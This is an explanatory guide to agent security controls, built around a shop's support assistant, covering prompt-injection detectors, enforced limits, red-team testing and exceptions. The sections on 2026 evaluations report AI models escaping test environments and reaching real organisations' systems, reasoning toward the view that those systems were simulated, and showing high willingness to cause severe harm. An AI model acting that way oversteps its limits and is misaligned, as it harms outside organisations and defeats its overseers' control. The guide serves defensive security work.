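The conditions for requiring a control should refer to what an agent's credentials allow, because software can check that. If the condition were "high-risk agents", each team would have to rate its own agent and would have a reason to be lenient. Conditions based on what a team intends the agent to do are also weak, because an attacker can use permissions that the team never meant the agent to use.

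A threshold can also encourage people to stay just below it. If approval applied only to payments above $500, an agent or an attacker could avoid it by splitting a $5,000 payment into ten payments of $500. Applying the threshold to the daily total prevents this if the total covers all the agent's payments.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose requiring several agents to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it appears if they read the same hostile text, because an attack that fools one model often works on others. Counting such agreement as an enforced control would therefore be risky.

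When an agent gains more access or autonomy, it may come under a stricter rule. OpenAI recommends that before expanding an agent's reach, a company document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. Srivastava adds that evidence from a less autonomous version doesn't carry over to a more autonomous one. For example, if staff rejected 20 bad refunds that an agent proposed, the company still doesn't know what would have happened if the agent had paid them itself.

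### Should every agent have a detector?

Specialists disagree most about detectors. GovTech makes them a cardinal control for agents that search the web, while David C wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

Detectors are fairly easy to add and can stop many simple attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* tested two small open models on 13 tasks, with 156 attacks per model for each defence. With a warning in the prompt and untrusted text marked, attacks succeeded in 42% of runs on the smaller model and 40% on the larger. With marking and a detector, they succeeded in 10% of runs on the smaller model and none on the larger.

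On the larger model, the detector did better than strict enforced limits, which let through 8% of attacks. Every attack that passed the limits made the agent write a false report. Writing the report, like sending the altered schedule to John Doe, was a permitted action with the wrong content. A detector can sometimes catch the hostile text before it reaches the report.

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Detector alarms could also give early warning, but an attacker who has already tested the wording elsewhere may not trigger any.

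The main argument against requiring detectors is that they encourage false confidence. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and GovTech itself warns that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones. The experiment used a fixed set of attacks, so its result of zero doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and defences, concludes that a detector's measured value depends on which attacks are in the benchmark and how much damage blocking harmless tasks does. In a simulation where the attacker fully controlled the model, adding marking and a detector to strict limits left the success rate at 23%.

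Detectors can obstruct legitimate work too. The smaller model completed 71% of its ordinary tasks with strict limits alone, but only 44% when the researchers added marking and a detector. The larger model completed nearly all its tasks either way. A company would therefore have to measure the effect on each model it used.

For the support assistant, false confidence in a detector could cost far more than the detector saves. After the shop limits lookups and replies, the expected loss is about $2,200 a year, with $200 from record theft and $2,000 from refunds. A detector that stopped 90% of successful attacks would save $1,980 of that. But if the shop removed the limits because the detector performed well, the expected loss from record theft alone would rise from $200 to $40,000. This calculation estimates only the cost of that mistake, because nobody appears to have measured how often companies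 make it.

A middle position is to require detectors but grant no extra permissions because of them. The team would choose its enforced controls as if the detector were switched off, then add the detector to reduce the number of attacks that reach those controls. OpenAI supports the restriction on permissions. It says advisory checks, such as a model that reviews proposed actions, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules that software enforces on agents, similarly recommends that teams first find out whether software can enforce the most important requirements, then use model-based checks for the critical ones it can't enforce.

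Letting no permission depend on the detector avoids the worst consequence of false confidence, but it weakens the case for requiring a detector everywhere. The detector is then useful only for reducing losses that the enforced controls don't prevent, and these vary between agents. It would add almost nothing for an agent that reads only the company's own price list. It might help a lot when an agent summarises outside documents for a board meeting, because no limit on the agent's tools can prevent a false summary.

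The support assistant is a borderline case. With the error rates used earlier, a detector would raise about 590 alarms a year, 500 of them false. Checking each for two minutes would cost about $790, leaving roughly $1,200 of the $1,980 saving to run the detector. If refund attempts rose tenfold, the detector could prevent about $18,000 of fraud and might be better than approving every refund, as long as the attacks remained simple.

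The better rule is therefore to forbid teams from relying on a detector when they set an agent's permissions, and to recommend detectors for agents that read text from strangers. A company can also require a detector where false content would be harmful and enforced controls can't prevent it. The detector will sometimes be wrong, but the company can still enforce and check the requirement, because software can ensure that every incoming message passes through the detector.

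### Requirements and unapproved agents

Every added requirement gives teams a reason to avoid the approval process. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". For example, an employee who can't get an agent approved might run one under a personal login, without logs or limits.

A company should consider how a rule will affect people who may not follow it, because a single unapproved agent could cancel the rule's benefit. Suppose a company has 20 approved agents that each lose $2,000 a year, and a new requirement would halve those losses, saving $20,000 a year. If the requirement drove one team to use an unapproved agent that lost $50,000 a year, the company would be worse off. These figures are invented, and OpenAI gives no data on how often teams behave this way.

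The objection is strongest against rules that prevent little harm, such as requiring a detector for every agent, and much weaker against controls that close unacceptable paths. If the company dropped the lookup limit to keep teams within the approval process, approved agents would have the same weakness it feared in unapproved ones.

A company can also make unapproved agents harder to run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent that is missing from a trusted registry. If the customer database enforces this, a team can't avoid the rules by skipping the approval form. The registry won't stop an employee from copying records into an outside service by hand, or from letting an agent use the employee's own account if the database can't distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's.

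Making the approved route easier helps in those cases. GovTech acknowledges that controls can be a burden for developers and recommends giving developers tools to implement them. If the shop built the lookup limit into a shared service, the next team could use it without writing its own. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

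Some enforced controls don't make an agent less useful. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found signs that strict rules helped models find safe ways to complete their tasks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, strict limits raised the smaller model's completion rate from 50% to 71% because they blocked unauthorised actions that the model had attempted by mistake, but they didn't change the larger model's rate. A team that expects a control to obstruct its work should test that assumption before asking to omit it.

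### The support assistant's requirements

The shop can now set the status of each control.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The database checks every lookup and allows only the record of the ticket's customer | Mandatory | Needed to prevent bulk theft |
| The mail software sends replies only to that customer's address on file | Mandatory | Needed to prevent bulk theft and phishing |
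| The payment system refuses refunds above $500 or the purchase price, and pays only the original card | Mandatory | Keeps each false refund small |
| The payment system holds automatic refunds for staff once they total $1,000 in a day | Mandatory | Limits the damage if the estimate of attempts is wrong |
| Software logs every tool call, and staff can stop the assistant and revoke its credentials | Mandatory | Allows the shop to find fraud and respond |
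| A detector screens incoming email | Recommended | Would save slightly more than it costs if it is cheap to run |
| The system prompt warns the model about instructions in emails | Recommended | Costs almost nothing, but the model may ignore it |
| Staff approve every refund | Not required | Costs $4,000 a year to prevent at most $2,000 of expected loss |

The refund limits are mandatory even though false refunds are not an unacceptable outcome. The shop decided against requiring approval for every refund because each fraud could cost it no more than $500, and that reason would no longer hold if a developer could raise the limit without asking. The shop also needs the logs to know how much fraud occurs. If it loses more than eight $500 refunds a year to fraud, the total will pass $4,000 and it should reconsider requiring approval.

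## Checking, waiving and revising the requirements

The shop has chosen five mandatory controls for its support assistant and now has to confirm that each one works. It also needs a procedure for teams that can't meet a requirement, and a list of changes that would make these choices outdated.

### Testing a block without the model

The best way to test an enforced control is to attempt what it forbids. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, which covers basic security measures such as patching software and keeping backups, rates a simulated attempt as excellent evidence that a control works. It rates reading the setting in the live system as good evidence, a screenshot of the setting as fair, and a policy document or verbal assurance as poor.

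The tester should make the attempt without using the model. If someone asks the support assistant for another customer's record and the assistant declines, the database may never have received a request, so the refusal doesn't show whether the lookup limit works. A short script can send the request directly to the database. It should use the assistant's credentials and run on the assistant's server, because an administrator's account may have different permissions and an office laptop may connect through a different firewall.

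For each forbidden action, the tester should also try a permitted one. Every request fails when a database is offline, so a blocked request shows that the control works only if the same script can open the record it is supposed to reach. The tester should also check the destination, for example by confirming that no message arrived in the test mailbox.

| Control | Attempt that must fail | Attempt that must succeed |
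|---|---|---|
| Lookup limit | Open test customer B's record from test customer A's ticket | Open A's record from the same ticket |
| Reply limit | Email an address that the shop owns but that is not on A's file | Email A's address on file |
| Refund limits | Refund $501 on a $600 purchase; refund $60 on a $50 purchase; refund a different card | Refund $50 on the $50 purchase to the original card |
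| Daily limit | Pay a third $400 refund in one day without staff | Pay the first two |
| Log and shutdown | Use the assistant's credentials after staff revoke them | Find all the attempts above in the log |

The customers are invented and the shop owns the addresses, so a control that fails the test exposes nobody's data.

The daily-limit test can also expose an ambiguity in the rule. The shop decided to hold automatic refunds for staff "once they total $1,000 in a day". After two $400 refunds, the total is $800. Software that checks only the amount already paid would approve a third $400 refund, bringing the total to $1,200. In the worst case, it could pay out almost $1,500 in a day. Software that adds the new refund before checking the total would hold the third refund, as the shop intended.

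This kind of test gives a yes or a no, so running it a hundred times on the same settings adds little. The shop can run the whole set automatically every night and after every change. However, a pass covers only the route the script tried. If the assistant gains a tool that opens web links, the shop needs a new test for that tool even though the email test still passes.

### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

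A company should test whether an environment is isolated instead of relying on a description of it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that Anthropic's models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. Neither company knew it was open. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet access path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

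The prompt and the two companies' shared understanding were both poor evidence of isolation under the Australian grading. Attempting a connection from the test machine before the exercise began would have provided excellent evidence and shown that the environment was open.

The lack of complaints was no evidence of isolation either, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first review had missed because the search left out some relevant transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

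Anthropic also withdrew the part of its July explanation that accepted the models' stated belief that the real systems were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. But it believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. A working network block would have stopped the models regardless of what they believed. By comparison, Anthropic found that its auto-mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

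Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation they run. It also asks them to phrase limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim can give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

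### Tests that produce a rate

Detectors and model training need a different kind of test. A red team, a group that attacks a system at its owner's request, sends many hostile messages and reports the share that succeed. Some uncertainty remains even if none succeed. If p is again the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that n independent attempts all fail drops to 5% when n is roughly 3 ÷ p. If 300 attacks all fail, that supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that p is below about 1%. To support a claim that p is below 0.5%, the shop would need about 600 attempts without a success. The result would apply only to attacks like the ones it tried.

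The shop has to repeat this test when the model changes. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents and ran several models through the simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation measured willingness to attack systems outside an exercise, so its rates don't apply to prompt injection, but they show how much a behavioural result can change between models. The lookup test doesn't involve the model, so changing the model doesn't affect its result.

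The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends regular red teaming for agents but doesn't specify how often. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks, so two vendors' results may come from tests of different difficulty. Anyone comparing models should test each one with the same attacks.

### How widely organisations apply the controls

Adoption surveys need the same scrutiny as other evidence. A company that ticks a box to say it limits its agents' permissions has given only a verbal assurance, which is poor evidence under the Australian grading. The source also matters, because a business that sells agent security gains from reporting that few companies are protected. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) draws on a survey that excluded only 2 of 194 government entities, but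 it covers cyber security in general, so it can't provide an adoption rate for controls on agents.

Audits are more informative because someone inspects the systems. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. In a separate review, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using to train models for problems including misconfiguration, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Anthropic conducted both audits itself and chose what to publish. The 10% figure also includes faults unrelated to security, so it doesn't estimate how many companies run agents without adequate limits. Still, since a developer with a large security staff found such errors in its own systems, a company that has never checked has little reason to assume it has none.

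### Who is responsible for which control

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief divides responsibility for agent security among five groups. The right-hand column shows how this division applies to the support assistant.

| Group | What the Forum expects | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate likely uses, assess general risks and keep improving defences against injection and memory poisoning | The company that sells the model |
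| Deployers | Isolate the agent, limit its privileges, validate inputs and outputs, monitor it and keep logs where appropriate | The shop |
| Tool and harness providers | Supply tools, or the software that runs the agent loop | The maker of the email connector |
| Third parties | May be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority | The card company |
| Users | Decide what the agent is for and which permissions it gets | The shop again, because its customers can't set permissions |

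Most of the enforced controls fall to the deployer. The Forum represents AI developers, who benefit from leaving this work to their customers, but the division also has a practical reason, since only the shop can set permissions in its own customer database. The brief is weaker on tool providers, because it describes what they supply but gives them no specific duty. A malicious package like postmark-mcp shows why a deployer must assign that duty.

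Shared responsibility can leave a control with no owner, as the open connection between Anthropic and Irregular shows. The shop should name one person for each requirement, and that person should arrange the test even if a vendor operates the control. The Australian assessment guide has a separate result, "no visibility", for when an assessor can't see enough of a control to judge it. The shop should record that result for any vendor's tool it can't test, and treat the control as unproven.

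A deployer can also ask vendors for what it needs to run these checks. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again*, a legal commentary, suggests asking how a vendor restricts network access during its own evaluations. A shop that buys a finished model would probably get more use from these terms:

- attack success rates for the exact version it will run, with the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and whether the attackers could adapt;
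- notice before the vendor changes the model, a tool's description or a tool's permissions, with time to retest;
- a test account in which the shop can attempt forbidden actions;
- logs of any tool calls that run on the vendor's servers;
- a deadline for telling the shop about security incidents.

A small shop may not be able to negotiate all of this, but it can still compare vendors' answers before buying and set its own limits on a vendor tool's access to the shop's data.

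### What an exception must contain

Sometimes a team can't meet a mandatory requirement on time. The Australian assessment guide describes two such cases. In the first, an organisation couldn't patch a low-risk server, so it assigned someone to own the risk, added strong substitute controls and planned to retire the server within two months. The assessor accepted the exception. In the second, an organisation left multi-factor authentication off a cloud service because turning it on would take effort and annoy users. It added no substitute, and the assessor rejected its decision to accept the risk.

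The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021) requires any substitute for a measure to provide equivalent protection. An organisation that skips an entire measure and buys cyber insurance instead gets the lowest rating, both for that measure and overall, because insurance might cover the cost of stolen records but would not prevent the theft.

Suppose the shop's payment system can't enforce the $1,000 daily limit until its supplier delivers an update in six weeks. An acceptable exception might look like this:

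| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement and scope | The daily refund limit, for the support assistant only |
| Owner | The head of payments |
| Reason | The supplier's update arrives in six weeks |
| Substitute control | The refund tool refuses any refund above $50 and stops after 20 refunds a day |
| Test | Attempt a $51 refund and a 21st refund |
| Expiry | After six weeks, software disables the refund tool unless the daily limit is working |
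| Residual risk | Another tool with access to the payment system could bypass the substitute |
| Accepted by | The finance director |

The substitute keeps the assistant's maximum daily payout at $1,000 (20 × $50), but staff have to handle the larger refunds. If 2,000 of the shop's 3,000 refunds a year exceed $50, staff would handle about 230 of them in six weeks, which would take less than eight hours at two minutes each.

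The Australian guide also calls for a risk rating before and after the substitute is applied, and a date for reviewing it. No approval should last longer than a year. An automatic expiry is safer than a reminder because it ends the exception even if everyone forgets about it.

The Australian Signals Directorate plans to retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The framework's rules for exceptions are still a useful model because they don't depend on which eight measures the agency chose.

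### Requirements that allow no exception

No one should be able to waive a control that closes a path to an unacceptable outcome. For the shop, these controls are the limits on lookups and replies. The organisation has already decided not to accept the outcome, so nobody can accept the residual risk without reopening that decision. A team could still replace the control with a different enforced method that closes the same path, though GovTech would not allow this for its cardinal controls.

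The shop should also refuse exceptions for the tool-call log and the ability to shut down the assistant. It needs the log to tell whether a substitute control is working, and it needs to be able to stop the assistant quickly if an exception goes wrong.

If the lookup limit fails during a busy week, the shop should turn the assistant off until the limit works again, because the shop ruled out bulk theft regardless of the average cost. Staff would then have to answer about 137 emails a day, which at ten minutes each and $40 an hour would cost about $910 a day. Leaving the assistant on without the limit would restore the original expected loss from record theft of $400,000 a year, or about $1,100 a day. The two amounts are close, and turning the assistant off would cost more if staff were slower, but the decision should be the same.

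### Events that reopen the ranking

The list of attack paths describes an agent at one moment, so after some changes the team should review the list again before the changed agent goes live.

| Event | What may be different | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or wider permission | The harm an attacker could do | Trace the paths that end in the tool, and write a test for each limit |
| A new data source | The ways in for an attacker | Trace the paths that begin there |
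| A new model or version | The attack success rate | Repeat the red-team tests and update the expected losses |
| More autonomy | The actions that happen without approval | Check the unacceptable outcomes again, then the expected losses |
| An incident | Any of the estimates | Look for the same weakness in every agent |

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. A team that wants the assistant to pay larger refunds should therefore present new test results, since months without a reported problem could just mean that nobody noticed one.

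An incident at another company can be reason enough for a review. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and had identified its first three incidents by the following day. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched for any sign of internet access, whereas a search for the same flaw would have missed them.

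### Signs of decay

Controls can also weaken without any single event that would trigger a review. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". A very high approval rate may be a sign of this, but it is hard to interpret on its own. If staff receive 1,000 requests a year and five are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, only slightly less than the 100% approved by a reviewer who reads nothing.

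The shop can tell them apart by planting harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should reject. If staff reject 12 out of 20, they would probably miss about two of the five harmful requests in a year. Software should discard any planted request that a reviewer approves.

Dismissed warnings can also show that a review process is failing. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had rejected valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By the spring of 2026, it was also producing environments faster than its checks could vet them. It stopped changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass again before use. A company whose queue of unreviewed agents keeps growing may also have to pause approvals, or reviewers will be under pressure to clear the queue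 without looking closely.

Allow lists and permissions tend to grow because people ask for additions and seldom ask for removals. A US government announcement of the Five Eyes guidance, which TechNation reprinted, lists this "privilege creep" among the risks of agents. The shop could remove any destination that the assistant hasn't contacted in 90 days and see whether anyone needs it back. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more thorough approach in which software grants a permission for one task and revokes it right after. This is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

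Even with a one-year limit, an exception can become permanent if its owner renews it by habit and someone approves it each year. The shop could require a more senior person to approve each renewal, and ask the owner what has changed since the last one. If several teams keep renewing exceptions to the same requirement, the requirement may be flawed. The shop should then test whether the teams' substitute controls close the same attack paths. If they do, it can rewrite the requirement to permit those controls. Otherwise, the affected agents should lose the tools that depend on the missing control.
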